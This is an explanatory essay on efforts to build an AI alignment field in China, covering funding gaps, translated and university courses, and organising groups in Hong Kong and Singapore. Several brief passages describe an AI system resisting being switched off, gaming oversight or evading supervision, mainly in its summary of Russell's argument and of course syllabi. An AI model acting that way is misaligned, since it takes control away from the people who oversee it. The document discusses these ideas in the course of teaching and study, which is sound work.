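Someone who seemed to know the field-builders well gave a simpler reason for the lack of results. About ten people, with varying degrees of Chinese background, had been working on it for a few years, and they were short of money and, even more so, of talented people. A group that small could easily fail to create a research field in a country of 1.4 billion even if nobody disliked the EA label. The commenter who had given the magazine interview also thought it unfair to say the field-builders were merely hoping for a field, and pointed out that effective altruism had been much less mainstream even in the United States five years earlier.

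Lao Mein's first explanation, in the April post, was a lack of people who could move between Western effective altruism and Chinese technical circles. He called this the main reason he could find. If he was right, dropping the EA label would help only a little.

In the second thread, a critic blamed the language barrier almost entirely and expected Chinese audiences to be about as receptive as Western ones once someone presented the arguments well. The critic thought even political leaders could judge a talk of under ten minutes for themselves. Lao Mein answered that no sane politician would trust "online hysteria" over their own experts. His colleagues' reaction is evidence against the language explanation, because they understood the idea, found it interesting and did nothing. But they may not have been typical, and a conversation at work is very different from a course in Chinese.

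Some senior scientists were already taking the subject seriously. In *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions*, jskatt asked who was working on it, and a research analyst at Concordia replied with examples from a February 2022 talk. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, both members of a committee that advises on national AI policy, had written with colleagues about the risks of artificial general intelligence and possible countermeasures. They drew on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and noted that the subject had received relatively little attention in China. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI scientist, signed both the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments and the May statement on extinction risk, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. A commenter asked Lao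 Mein whether the Chinese signatures on the May statement had changed his mind, but the thread has no answer from him.

These scientists mattered more than a handful of signatures suggests. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) trace the China AI Safety and Development Association, a national body, to concerns among a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, before Lao Mein wrote that he saw no field. If his guess was close, he was right that few people had jobs in alignment, but he was wrong if he meant that nobody with influence cared. The scientists' example also supports part of his case, because they could take ideas from Western books on AI risk without joining the movement that promoted them.

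The Concordia analyst added that many Chinese AI safety researchers worked on robustness (keeping systems reliable under unusual conditions) and interpretability, and fewer on topics closer to alignment. Lao Mein recommended interpretability, so universities were already paying some people to do the kind of work he wanted. His figure of under ten depends on leaving them out.

### The alignment group that paid its own way

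According to Lao Mein, the only group in China doing technical alignment work was CSAGI, the Center for Safe AGI, whose website had been dead for a while. Lao Mein said the group's founder was paying for everything himself and could not work out how to get Western non-profit funding.

The founder, Zhu Xiaohu, joined the thread and thanked Lao Mein for the mention. He wrote that the group was doing fundamental research, that progress was slow because it lacked money and had "restricted intellectual resources", and that it would share its work when ready. Lao Mein asked whether Zhu had approached effective altruists in China, who had said they would be interested in funding him. Zhu did not reply in the thread.

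Zhu studies the ontological crisis. An AI system's goal refers to things in its model of the world, and if the system learns a very different model, those things may no longer be in it. For example, a machine with the goal of protecting people might come to represent the world only as particles, and would then need to work out which particles are people. Zhu's *Ontological anti-crisis and AI safety* proposed designing the system's categories from the start so that they can change without causing such a crisis. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute (*Xiaohu Zhu*), he described setting upper and lower bounds on the categories a system needs for a given task, and studying what happens when one set of categories absorbs another. His tools include model theory, the branch of logic that studies which structures make a set of statements true.

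Zhu couldn't find funding even though he was well connected. According to the Foresight Institute's profile *2021 Fellow Zhu Xiaohu*, he had founded University AI, which trains individuals and large firms in AI, and had studied AI safety since 2016. He had translated the *Alignment Newsletter* and several books on AI safety, and was building a research team in China. *Xiaohu Zhu*, a profile on the staff biography site The Org, dates the Center for Safe AGI to November 2019, but no other source confirms this.

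Zhu founded the only alignment group Lao Mein could name. He could read the English research and had links with Western institutes, so he was the kind of go-between Lao Mein said China lacked. If Lao Mein was right that Chinese effective altruists were willing to fund Zhu, dislike of effective altruism doesn't explain his lack of money either. Lao Mein's theory was that each side assumed the other would have made contact if funding were needed. Funders may also have found the project hard to judge, since the research was abstract and the group had not yet shared it.

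### What the money would buy

One objection to paying well is that it attracts people who are motivated by money. Lao Mein says his colleagues would move to AI safety for a good salary, but they would presumably leave again, taking their training with them, if a company building more powerful AI offered more. For this reason, one organiser of a Western training programme has suggested paying about 30 per cent less than a technology internship, to deter people who plan to go on to capabilities work. Lao Mein wanted high pay mainly because it would raise the subject's standing, so a few departures would matter less to him than to someone who wanted every trainee to stay.

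The two sides also disagree about what alignment work requires. Several people in the April thread thought it takes unusually clear thinking, and one recalled complaints that earlier field-building had attracted people who made no progress on the central problem. Lao Mein replied that he and his colleagues already understood the problem and "just want to be paid to solve it". His ten Shanghai graduates could start immediately if alignment is mostly engineering. But if researchers still need to work out what the problem is, high salaries might attract many capable people who work on something easier, though even they could make the subject respectable.

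There is no record of anyone trying Lao Mein's plan as he described it, so his comparison between ten graduates and ten field-builders is still a guess. Companies have come closest to it. Lao Mein was enthusiastic when a reader of the May post suggested setting up alignment departments inside existing technology firms, because people could then make a career of the subject. In October 2026, Wagner and Lindblad covered a new safety department at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, in *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter that happens to share the post's name.

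## The case for teaching alignment in Chinese as a technical subject

A safety department such as ByteDance's needs recruits who already know the subject. Some people who want more of this work in China would therefore start by teaching alignment as a research topic, in Chinese and with the backing of scientists students already respect. Students wouldn't have to join a movement first. Lao Mein also wanted alignment to look like ordinary science, but he relied on salaries to attract people. Supporters of teaching think students have to come across the problem before they will look for a job working on it.

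### Why translate a course first

The argument is clearest in a 2022 EA Forum thread, where jskatt asked whether AGI Safety Fundamentals had a Mandarin equivalent, since most alignment projects seemed to be for English speakers. Someone replied that a proposal to translate effective altruist writing had just won a competition run by the Future Fund, a short-lived grantmaker.

A commenter in the thread welcomed the prize but objected that the proposal covered only general ideas. A reader who wants to do good must first come to like effective altruism, then decide that alignment is important, then want to work on it. If, for illustration, one reader in five continued at each step, only one in 125 would complete all three. The commenter believed that in 2022 that person would have found few or no structured ways to learn alignment in Mandarin.

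The commenter also thought that most of the usual preparation was unnecessary. Introductions to effective altruism often explain the quality-adjusted life year, a unit for comparing health programmes, and the PlayPump, a stock example of wasted charity in which children's roundabouts were meant to pump water for African villages. A student can understand alignment without either. They only need to understand why AI might be extremely dangerous and why very capable systems might arrive soon, and the second point takes much less explaining in 2026 than it did when the commenter was writing.

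The commenter added that translating alignment material might also be safer than translating general EA material, but gave no reasons. One plausible reason is that people can study training methods without being asked to join anything. Another is that a translator can correct a clumsy technical term in the next edition, while a movement may not be able to change the first impression it made. But a course on who controls powerful machines is closer to politics than one on image recognition, and another participant warned that anything in Chinese would have to get past the censors.

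The long route through effective altruism may have an advantage, because people who take it tend to arrive already worried about catastrophe and may choose their research accordingly. A student who signs up because language models are fashionable could learn the same methods and apply them to problems unrelated to catastrophe, such as making a chatbot more polite.

The preference for respected scientists has a parallel in the United States. Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, explained in *CHAI Progress Report* (2022) that the centre sent most of its papers to the most selective general AI conferences because it did not want its approach confined to "a relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". In China, prominent scientists may also influence policy. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think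 about risks from AI?* argues that the views of leading intellectuals help to shape what Chinese officials and companies do, and that Xi Jinping does not decide all policy himself.

### Concordia's lectures and Russell's book

Concordia ran a lecture series on alignment that its research analyst called the first in China. The analyst described it in jskatt's thread soon after it ended. The speakers the analyst named were Rohin Shah, who started the *Alignment Newsletter*; Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, a popular book on the field; the physicist Max Tegmark; and the researchers Paul Christiano, David Krueger and Jacob Steinhardt. Concordia translated several alignment texts into Chinese to advertise the series.

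The syllabus was hard to improve on, because several of the speakers had shaped the field. But all six worked in the West, so the series provided the technical subject without the local authority that the argument also calls for. The analyst did not say how many people attended, what language the speakers used or what anyone did afterwards. Students could attend without joining the effective altruism movement, but people with links to it did much of the work. Brian Tse, who had started the Hong Kong group in 2015, is Concordia's founder and chief executive, according to Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024).

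An earlier programme, the Tianxia Fellowship, had closer ties to the movement. CHAI (2020) reported hosting it for an online meeting in April 2020, so the Tianxia network had at least one cohort of fellows by then. It is harder to establish how long the fellowship lasted, what the fellows read and how many there were. CHAI also invited 24 Chinese participants to its 150-person workshop in 2020, because it wanted to help policymakers avoid an arms race and to encourage Chinese work on Russell's approach.

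Russell's book *Human Compatible* is the best example of alignment reaching Chinese readers with the endorsement of senior local figures. CHAI expected the Mandarin edition in October 2020, and Russell later listed Chinese among the translations published by the end of 2021. According to the Concordia analyst, Huang Tiejun and the chairperson of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a leading Chinese laboratory, endorsed the book in 2021. Zhang Hongjiang discussed it and the safety of artificial general intelligence with Russell at a prestigious Chinese AI conference.

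Russell's book suits this approach because it presents loss of control as an engineering problem, which a computer science student can follow without holding any view on charity or future generations. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. If they leave something out of the objective, the machine gives it no weight, and it may resist being stopped because it could then no longer reach the objective. Russell proposes that the machine should instead aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and treat people's behaviour as evidence about them. Such a machine can treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was about to do something people didn't want.

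Endorsing a book is a small commitment, but some of the interest lasted. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a list of people involved in meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists, shows Huang, by then BAAI's chairman, as a signatory of the statement from the Beijing meeting. In June 2023 the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi) held a public dialogue with Russell in Beijing, according to Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023). Russell had also accepted Tsinghua University's invitation to join the academic committee of its institute for international AI governance. It would be useful to know how many copies the Chinese edition sold and who bought them.

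Someone in jskatt's thread quoted a list of Chinese translations that also included Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. CHAI put the *Alignment Newsletter*'s email readership at more than 1,700 in 2020, but did not say how many read it in Mandarin.

The most recent project is a Chinese library of "core EA content", the kind of material the 2022 commenter wanted to put second. Tlön, a group that translates work on effective altruism and existential risk, lists the library as in preparation and already has versions in Italian, Japanese, Korean, Spanish and Turkish. Tlön also plans to translate *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and the appendices to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on extinction from AI. Both would be closer to an alignment course than the library, but Tlön plans to translate them only into European languages.

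### Courses at Chinese universities

A Chinese edition of AGI Safety Fundamentals, if one exists, is hard to find from outside China, but a handful of university courses can be confirmed. These courses have little to do with the small groups, which may be their main advantage, since a university can offer credits and a room every year even after a particular student organiser graduates.

Yixin Zhu and Yaodong Yang teach Peking University's course, "Large Language Models and Alignment". Yixin Zhu is a different person from Zhu Xiaohu of the Center for Safe AGI. His August 2024 entry for the course describes it as an autumn course for advanced undergraduates and graduate students, open to Tsinghua students as well. It covers theory, algorithms and hardware, including ways to speed up computing, so a good deal of the term is probably spent on general engineering rather than alignment. Russell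 and a colleague taught a graduate course at Berkeley in 2018 with a narrower title, "Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence".

Supporters of this approach have teachers like Yang in mind. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*, he is an assistant professor at Peking University and chief scientist for language model safety at BAAI, and has led alignment work on several models, including Baichuan2 and HKGAI, a series backed by the Hong Kong government. His students can therefore see alignment as part of a normal and successful scientific career, which an informal reading group could not show them.

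His team has also written an introduction in Chinese, *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which is meant to give beginners a complete overview and has a companion website of tutorials and papers. A student anywhere in China could use these without enrolling at a famous university or meeting an effective altruist.

The Beijing Institute of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (BIMSA) ran a shorter course in Beijing in April 2025 for graduate students and professionals who already had machine learning experience. Tsinghua University's *Safety of Large Language Models* (2025) lists morning sessions on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays from 16 to 25 April, which makes five sessions and about twelve hours of teaching. The description is in English, and the teaching may have been too.

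NYU Shanghai, where Arghya's fellowship had failed to get official approval, later included AI safety in *AI Series*, its own short online course from spring 2024. The course, in Chinese and English, covers how critical AI safety is to humanity, then turns to other social values and to people whom discussions of AI governance have tended to leave out. There is no sign that the fellowship influenced the course, but the university could apparently include AI safety in its own teaching more easily than it could host a student group with foreign links working on the subject.

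AI Safety Hong Kong is also planning a fellowship. Figures for applicants, places or completion are hard to find for the mainland courses, so it is difficult to tell how popular they are. The English course has better records. Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* reported a cohort of about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) found that 67 per cent of participants in a later version attended the eighth session and half completed a project. Universities keep similar records, but they have less reason to publish them than an organisation that depends on donors.

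### The English syllabus, week by week

EA Cambridge, a local chapter, designed and ran the English course, and its team later became BlueDot Impact. The team expected the course to be most useful to people with technical backgrounds, though Ngo, in *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, also wanted people from other fields to be able to follow it. None of the Chinese courses is presented as a translation, but going through BlueDot's outline in order shows where they overlap with the English course.

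BlueDot begins with how and why people might build more advanced AI. BIMSA's *Safety of Large Language Models* begins with two lectures on transformers, the design behind current language models, and how developers train these models. This is reasonable for engineers, but someone who starts there might finish without having considered what a much more capable system would do.

The second unit covers what alignment is and why it is difficult. Ji and colleagues explain this much as an English-language course would. Alignment means making an AI system behave in line with human intentions and values, and the danger from failure grows as systems become more capable. They cite the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Wang, Zi and Liu (2026) also start with a warning in *第9讲 对齐* ("Lecture 9: Alignment"), their slides for a Chinese course on language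 processing. They quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want.

Two slides later, Wang and colleagues define alignment more narrowly, as making sure that what a model writes is harmless, truthful, helpful and unbiased. Their examples are a model that writes about space travel when the user wanted a story about the environment, one that responds with hate speech to a question about relationships, and one that helps somebody write a computer virus. These are real failures, but a person can recognise each of them by reading the output, whereas Wiener worried about machines that people might not be able to correct in time.

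BlueDot's third unit covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Chinese teachers know this subject well. Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center* lists an algorithm called Safe RLHF and a dataset called BeaverTails among the achievements of Yang's team, so students who learn Safe RLHF learn it from the people who developed it. The algorithm uses one model to score an answer's helpfulness and another to score its harmfulness, then trains the system to be as helpful as it can while keeping harm below a limit.

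The fourth unit, scalable oversight, covers how to supervise systems whose work is too complex for people to check. None of BIMSA's opening lectures covers this directly. The closest is the third, on detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but a person with a reference book can often still catch those.

BlueDot's fifth unit and BIMSA's fourth lecture cover topics that look similar but involve different adversaries. BlueDot groups robustness with control and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model), and asks whether anything could game the methods of oversight. BIMSA's lecture is about adversarial attacks, in which a person feeds a model inputs that make it misbehave. Defences against a hostile user may also be useful against a model that is trying to evade supervision, but a student could master them without considering that a model might do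 this.

The next two units, on interpretability and technical governance, have clear counterparts in Ji and colleagues' overview. They organise the field around four goals: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). They also separate "forward alignment", training a system to have the right aims, from "backward alignment", checking the result and governing its use. Human control is a separate goal in this scheme, and ethics is more prominent than in BlueDot's unit titles.

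BlueDot's eighth unit covers how participants can contribute to AI safety, and a project follows. The descriptions of the Chinese courses don't mention anything similar. University courses seldom include this material, but it is what makes a course field-building as well as teaching. A lecturer could add a session on research careers without mentioning effective altruism.

### One word for safety and security

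The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security. English speakers usually distinguish the risk that a system might cause harm by itself from the risk that somebody might attack it, steal it or use it against the state. Readers have to work out from context which of these a Chinese title containing 安全 refers to.

Translators into English have to choose between "safety" and "security", or use both. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, used "Safety/Security" in *ChinAI #343* for a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, and again in a later issue for another of its reports. Wallstreetcn's English account of the dialogue between Yao and Russell gives the subject as "AI security and alignment", though the two men discussed how to control AI. Another work on the list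 in jskatt's thread has "Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence" in its English title, where an effective altruist would have written "safety".

The word 安全 can mean either safety or security, which can mislead students looking for a course. Google Cloud's *AI 时代安全性简介*, a three-hour beginners' course in Chinese, teaches companies to protect their AI systems from threats and attacks. A student who had heard that AI 安全 was an important new field could take the course, earn the certificate and learn nothing about alignment.

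The ambiguity may also help teachers. Security is a priority for the Chinese state, so a course on AI 安全 sounds like a contribution to official policy and can be justified without foreign vocabulary. But the course may also adopt the state's meaning of the word. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI and constrain Chinese scientists and companies. It also says that some of what the state means by AI safety and security is unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

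Teachers can avoid 安全 (*anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security") by using 对齐 (*duiqi*, "alignment"), as Ji and colleagues do in their title. This removes the confusion with computer security but not the political difficulty. If alignment means that a model follows human values, somebody has to decide whose values count, and a model that reliably refuses to discuss a banned subject might pass as well aligned.

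### What graduates of such courses work on

Critics of this approach worry that students will learn the techniques but that few will think much about the original concern, humans losing control of AI. The students would then write papers on robustness or on filtering harmful content. The Concordia analyst's account of the field in 2022 gives this worry some support, since it described fewer people working on alignment than on robustness.

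Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found that Chinese researchers had published nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI over the previous six months, with a substantial portion coming from 11 research groups. Some of the papers tested language models for "power-seeking" or "self-awareness", subjects clearly distinct from content moderation. Since the total was only about 90 papers, a few well-taught graduate students could make a visible difference. However, it is not clear how many of these researchers had taken a course in alignment or read Russell.

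Official institutions have been slower to treat loss of control as urgent, though they don't dismiss it. AI Safety in China reported in its 24th issue that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted the risk but ranked it medium-to-low priority because it thought such an event unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, the newsletter had a headline about China's AI regulator flagging loss-of-control risks. Students may now hear about the problem from the government before any foreign movement tells them about it, which weakens the case for teaching effective altruism first.

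In May 2026, Concordia's own tests of leading models showed that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating, as *AI Safety in China* reported. This fits the critics' worry, but commercial pressure could produce the same result whatever the developers had learned at university. A company quickly loses customers if its chatbot insults them, but it has less immediate reason to study whether a future system would resist being switched off.

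Teachers of the technical subject don't necessarily take a narrow view of it either. In a Hong Kong talk, *Safe and Value Alignment Towards Large AI Models*, Yang (2024) asked whether language models can truly be aligned and whether alignment makes them any safer. Students are more likely to take those questions seriously when they hear them from Yang, who helped build Safe RLHF, than when they read them on a translated forum.

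A simple test would be to ask students at the start and end of the Peking University course what they think could go wrong with advanced AI, then check what they are working on a few years later. If the critics are right, a teacher could add a session on loss of control to an existing course. Ji and colleagues have already written an introduction to the subject in Chinese.

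## The case for organising from Hong Kong and abroad

Peking University can teach alignment, but a student group with foreign links can't assume it will be as welcome, as Arghya found at NYU Shanghai. Organisers in Hong Kong have more freedom and can publish a calendar, give their own names and appeal to foreign donors, whereas the anonymous organisation on Manifund wouldn't even name its Chinese platforms. Some people therefore want to build groups in Hong Kong, in Singapore or among Chinese students overseas, and to reach the mainland from there.

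### Why Hong Kong

AI Safety Hong Kong, a volunteer group launched in April 2026, makes the case for organising from the city in its appeal on Manifund. The group accepts that Beijing, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Shanghai may have more of China's leading laboratories and technical talent. But it argues that Chinese AI companies incorporate, raise capital and launch products for the rest of the world in Hong Kong, which has its own legal and regulatory system. The Hong Kong government also wants the city to be a "superconnector" between the mainland and global markets. The group wants AI safety to be part of that role, and sent the government a submission during the consultation on its Five Year Plan.

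Sharadin (2023) had already argued in the Hong Kong Free Press that the city could lead on AI risk, pointing mainly to its record of managing landslide risk rather than its laboratories. Hong Kong built very fast from the 1950s, and people died in landslides. The government called in experts and set up what is now the Geotechnical Engineering Office, which manages the risk from new and existing development. Cities around the world now ask the office for advice. If Hong Kong regulated AI equally well, mainland officials might copy it. But the office is a government body with powers that a reading group lacks. AI Safety Hong Kong also complains that the government focuses mostly on developing and spreading AI, and says little about risks beyond bias, privacy and transparency.

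The argument about money has a gap, because a company can raise capital in Hong Kong while its engineers stay in Hangzhou. But the city does have investors, bankers and lawyers who deal with such companies, and the group's August webinar, *Why AI Safety is a Capital Allocation Problem*, was meant for people like these. The speaker was Jenny Xiao, a partner in a Silicon Valley venture fund who used to work at OpenAI. According to the webinar's advertising, a company's promise to pause for safety is weakest when keeping it would cost the most, so investors and board members have to change the incentives. If that is right, a fund manager in Hong Kong could have more influence on a Chinese laboratory than a student in Beijing. The appeal gives no example of an investor using such influence.

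### Out of Effective Altruism Hong Kong

The new group grew out of the city's older one, EA Hong Kong, whose managing director, Kenneth Chan, assembled the core team and runs it day to day. The team also includes a lawyer, a technology policy adviser and a product lead who works on risk at a bank. Their adviser, Tzu Kit Chan, used to run Stanford's alignment group and has advised more than 45 university and national groups. He wrote under the appeal that he had coached the team for over 20 hours, until it was meeting reliably every week and could handle unfamiliar decisions. Few mainland organisers in the public record mention this kind of help.

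EA Hong Kong already taught AI safety, but only as one subject among many. Its introductory course, the Horizon Fellowship, lasts eight weeks according to the group's EA Forum description. The *Horizon Fellowship Handbook* lists nine weeks, including eight weeks of readings. Participants start with the effectiveness mindset, differences in impact and "radical empathy", then cover pandemics and the long-term future before reaching AI safety and governance in week six. A commenter in jskatt's thread thought alignment students could skip a long route much like this one.

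Kenneth Chan gave the opening talk at the *EA Summit* in March 2026, on evidence and cost-effectiveness in philanthropy. A month later his new team, AI Safety Hong Kong, was advertising a talk on superintelligence. In its launch notice, the group said it wanted to take AI safety out of "the standard western bubbles". People curious about AI can now join a group in Hong Kong without first spending five weeks on other causes.

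### Reading groups and webinars

AI Safety Hong Kong's monthly reading group is easy to join. It asks people to read a paper, blog post or chapter in advance, discuss it from 6.30 to 8.30 pm and stay for drinks, but they can also come just for the drinks. The first meeting covered "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The second, at a law firm in the Central business district, covered a 15-to-20-minute article on evidence of misaligned AI. The group asked participants which examples they found compelling and what organisations should do if such behaviour became more common. Participants in AGI Safety Fundamentals, by comparison, prepare for about two and a half hours a week, so the reading group is more an introduction to the subject than training in it.

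The group reports that, on average, more than 40 people register for the 25 to 30 places and 20 to 25 attend. Attendance is higher than at EA Hong Kong's socials in 2023, which drew 8 to 20 people. The group also says it turns away half its registrants, but with 40 registrations it would be turning away between a quarter and two fifths. About a fifth of the people who get a place don't come, so an event with 40 places might draw around 32.

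The webinars are larger, but their attendance is weaker evidence of interest in Hong Kong. AI Safety Hong Kong reports that they usually average more than 50 live participants, with over 200 registrations for the most popular. The event listing for the second webinar, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, showed 40 people going, and the one for August showed 79. These figures are compatible with the group's average, but they count people who planned to attend, whether or not they did. The participants also live all over the world. LatestLaws, an Indian legal news site, advertised the first webinar to a global audience, and the totals don't separate participants in Hong Kong or mainland China from those elsewhere.

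The newsletter has more than 400 subscribers and gains 70 to 100 a month. At the reported open rate of 55 per cent, about 220 people open a typical issue.

### What the group plans, and what has happened since

All this had cost outside donors nothing. When it wrote the appeal, the group had raised no money and its members were paying the bills themselves. It asked for one of three amounts:

| Request | What it would pay for |
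|---|---|
| $20,000 | Another year of the current programme, with basic incorporation and shared office space |
| $60,000 | Larger venues, a room of its own for a year, an application for charitable status, a research programme and Chinese versions of its materials |
| $85,000 | All of this, a conference for about 150 people in mid-2027 and travel to conferences abroad |

None of the money would pay the core team stipends, as they have full-time jobs elsewhere. The group lists its dependence on their spare time as a risk. Even the largest request is less than Lao Mein wanted to spend on three Shanghai graduates. Manifund approved the project, but pledges take effect only if they reach the $20,000 minimum. At one point AI Safety Hong Kong had no bids, and it isn't clear how much it has raised since.

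The group worries about people who come to an event because its title mentions AI but never go on to work in safety, a problem it calls "audience without conversion". Its main remedy is a five-week introductory fellowship, adapted from BlueDot's course with extra readings that give a Chinese and regional perspective. It plans two cohorts of 10 to 15 people within a year, or 20 to 30 graduates in total. That is about as many per year as EA Hong Kong put through the Horizon Fellowship between 2020 and 2023. The group is also helping students start a society at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and wants societies at two or three more universities.

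AI Safety Hong Kong relies on outside programmes for more advanced training. ML4Good runs free, eight-day residential bootcamps with separate tracks for technical work and for governance and strategy. *Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25* describes the September 2025 bootcamp in Singapore as probably the first in Asia. AI Safety Hong Kong is to be the local partner for one in Hong Kong.

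It has a similar arrangement with the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), which teaches programmers for 14 weeks. Participants meet in their own city on Saturdays for remote teaching and study by themselves during the week. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* explains that many skilled engineers can't take up full-time fellowships overseas. It puts the cost of one round at 899 Australian dollars per participant, not counting organisers' pay. *Zac Broeren's Quick takes* reports that 9 of the 15 graduates TARA tracked from 2025 had a fellowship or a job in AI safety within a year. That is a good result, but the group is very small.

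*Technical Alignment Research Accelerator*, a notice for TARA's first round of 2026, listed seven cities, which did not include Hong Kong. Broeren named Hong Kong as one of twelve target cities for the second round, none of them on the mainland. Which cities went ahead would depend on the number and quality of applicants, and applications closed on 26 July.

AI Safety Hong Kong was still active in the autumn. Its *Enforcement Begins* announced a 1 September discussion with Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute about the European Union's new powers over AI developers. As of early December 2026, it is hard to find public confirmation that the TARA cohort, the ML4Good bootcamp or the fellowship has begun. The fellowship may not be late, since the group promised only a start in late 2026.

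### How far Hong Kong reaches into the mainland

The group says a growing number of people cross the border from Shenzhen for its events, which is the best evidence that it reaches the mainland, but it doesn't say how many or who they are. The host of Shenzhen's Astral Codex Ten meetup in spring 2026 expected people to speak mainly English, so some of the visitors may be expatriates who already follow these subjects. Attendance by engineers from a Shenzhen company who had never heard of AI safety would be much better evidence. The group could learn more about its visitors by asking for their home city and employer on its registration forms.

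The group has advertised all its known events so far in English, on Western platforms such as LessWrong, Luma, Substack and LinkedIn. Its budget includes Chinese versions of its materials only at the $60,000 level, so under the cheapest plan it would reach much the same audience for another year. The group itself warns that it might stay "a small English-speaking bubble" that never reaches the Chinese industry. It says it is talking to other groups that are translating popular material into Chinese.

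Effective Altruism Hong Kong made at least one small effort to reach people in mainland China. It put an undated application form for the Horizon Fellowship on a mainland survey site and asked for each applicant's WeChat account. The form doesn't show that anyone applied from the mainland, since the questions were in English and many people in Hong Kong also use WeChat.

Hong Kong's universities already attract people the volunteers would like to meet. The University of Hong Kong's *Hong Kong Global AI Governance Conference 2026* reports more than 400 participants and 38 speakers on 10 and 11 April, two days after the new group announced itself. The university also describes a closed meeting on 12 April, where policymakers, academics and people from industry discussed alignment and regulation across borders. A column on Thuppahi's Blog, *Hong Kong’s Cutting Edge in the World of AI Power*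 (2026), mentions speakers from Tsinghua, Alibaba and SenseTime at a recent conference in the city, probably the same one.

AI Safety Hong Kong therefore exaggerates when it writes that the global AI safety movement has "almost no connection" to Chinese researchers, laboratories and governance institutions. Concordia's work and Russell's contacts in Beijing also count against this claim. The group's argument about beginners is stronger, because a closed meeting of experts doesn't help a second-year student who wants to know what alignment is, but a reading group might.

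The Hong Kong group says its events and research are public, it approaches the government only through official consultations and it breaks no national security law. It also lists the risk of people it trains taking safety jobs abroad, which could leave the city with people interested in AI safety but few researchers.

### Singapore as neutral ground

Yuanyuan Sun and Jeffery Wang chose Singapore because they wanted to connect Chinese laboratories and officials with Western organisations, rather than run a student group or chapter. In Sun's *AI Governance Exchange (focus on China, AI safety), Seed Funding*, they proposed to explain the Chinese government to Western organisations, give Chinese laboratories material such as the EU's code of practice, and help others demonstrate dangerous AI capabilities in ways that make sense to Chinese policymakers.

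In an earlier version of the appeal, AI Governance Exchange said it wasn't based in China because the government tightly controls non-profits there. The later version leaves this out and stresses Singapore's independence from both Chinese and American control. Singapore was also a practical place to meet, because many Chinese and American researchers can't travel directly to each other's countries. Both could attend ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and an alignment workshop in Singapore in April 2025.

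The founders have experience both in mainland China and abroad. Wang had been a policy researcher at ByteDance in Beijing, and Sun, a former machine learning engineer, studied physics at Oxford. They were living on savings and asked for about $5,000 to register a non-profit company, plus $7,000 to $15,000 for a month's work in Singapore. They raised $12,365, about three times what the anonymous mainland project received, towards a goal of $20,000. Sun wrote that major AI governance organisations could vouch for the work but preferred not to name them in public, so outsiders can't tell whether any Chinese laboratory has used the material.

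Sun and Wang also argued that a Singapore organisation could do things that Chinese ones, such as Concordia, find too sensitive. This may be true, but Concordia has offices in both Beijing and Singapore, according to a speaker's biography for the event *AI Governance in Singapore*.

Newcomers in Singapore have more ways to continue than those in Hong Kong. Spectra's *[Reading Group] AI Safety* invited people to discuss Concordia's report on Singapore and other papers without reading them beforehand. The organisers of STARA sought about $15,300 to train 12 people in technical alignment. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* offered experienced researchers a full-time residential programme from 21 September to 4 December 2026. But these programmes mainly build up the field in Singapore. STARA planned to choose participants from the city's top universities and young professionals, and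 a mainland researcher would have to move there for the SASH fellowship.

### Chinese students overseas

Chinese students at British or American universities can start by joining the existing EA or AI safety group on their campus, where they can read the original texts and ask questions without wondering how the meeting will look to officials at home. A separate group for Chinese students might still help by holding discussions in Mandarin and keeping people in touch after they graduate. The Tianxia network did some of this, though apparently mostly for expatriates.

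Brian Tse, who went from an exchange at Harvard to the Hong Kong group and then to Concordia, is the clearest example of the whole route. People remember him because he succeeded, so judging how well the route works would also require counting the students who joined a group overseas and then dropped the subject or never went back.

Those who do go back may struggle to find one another. A graduate who returns to Shanghai from London could have no more luck searching the public lists than the student there did. One who moves to Shenzhen can at least find AI Safety Hong Kong's calendar and take a train across the border.

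## Whether politics keeps the groups small

A student who wants to start a society on a mainland campus needs the university's permission. Arghya, who founded the Arete Fellowship at NYU Shanghai in September 2022, tried to get it, failed, and paused the group after two semesters. No other mainland group has published as full an account of its work and its end, so the fellowship is the best available test of whether politics keeps these groups small. The account comes only from the founder, and the EA Forum's history of posts about China suggests that it was published around mid-2024, about a year after the last session.

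### Two semesters of the Arete Fellowship

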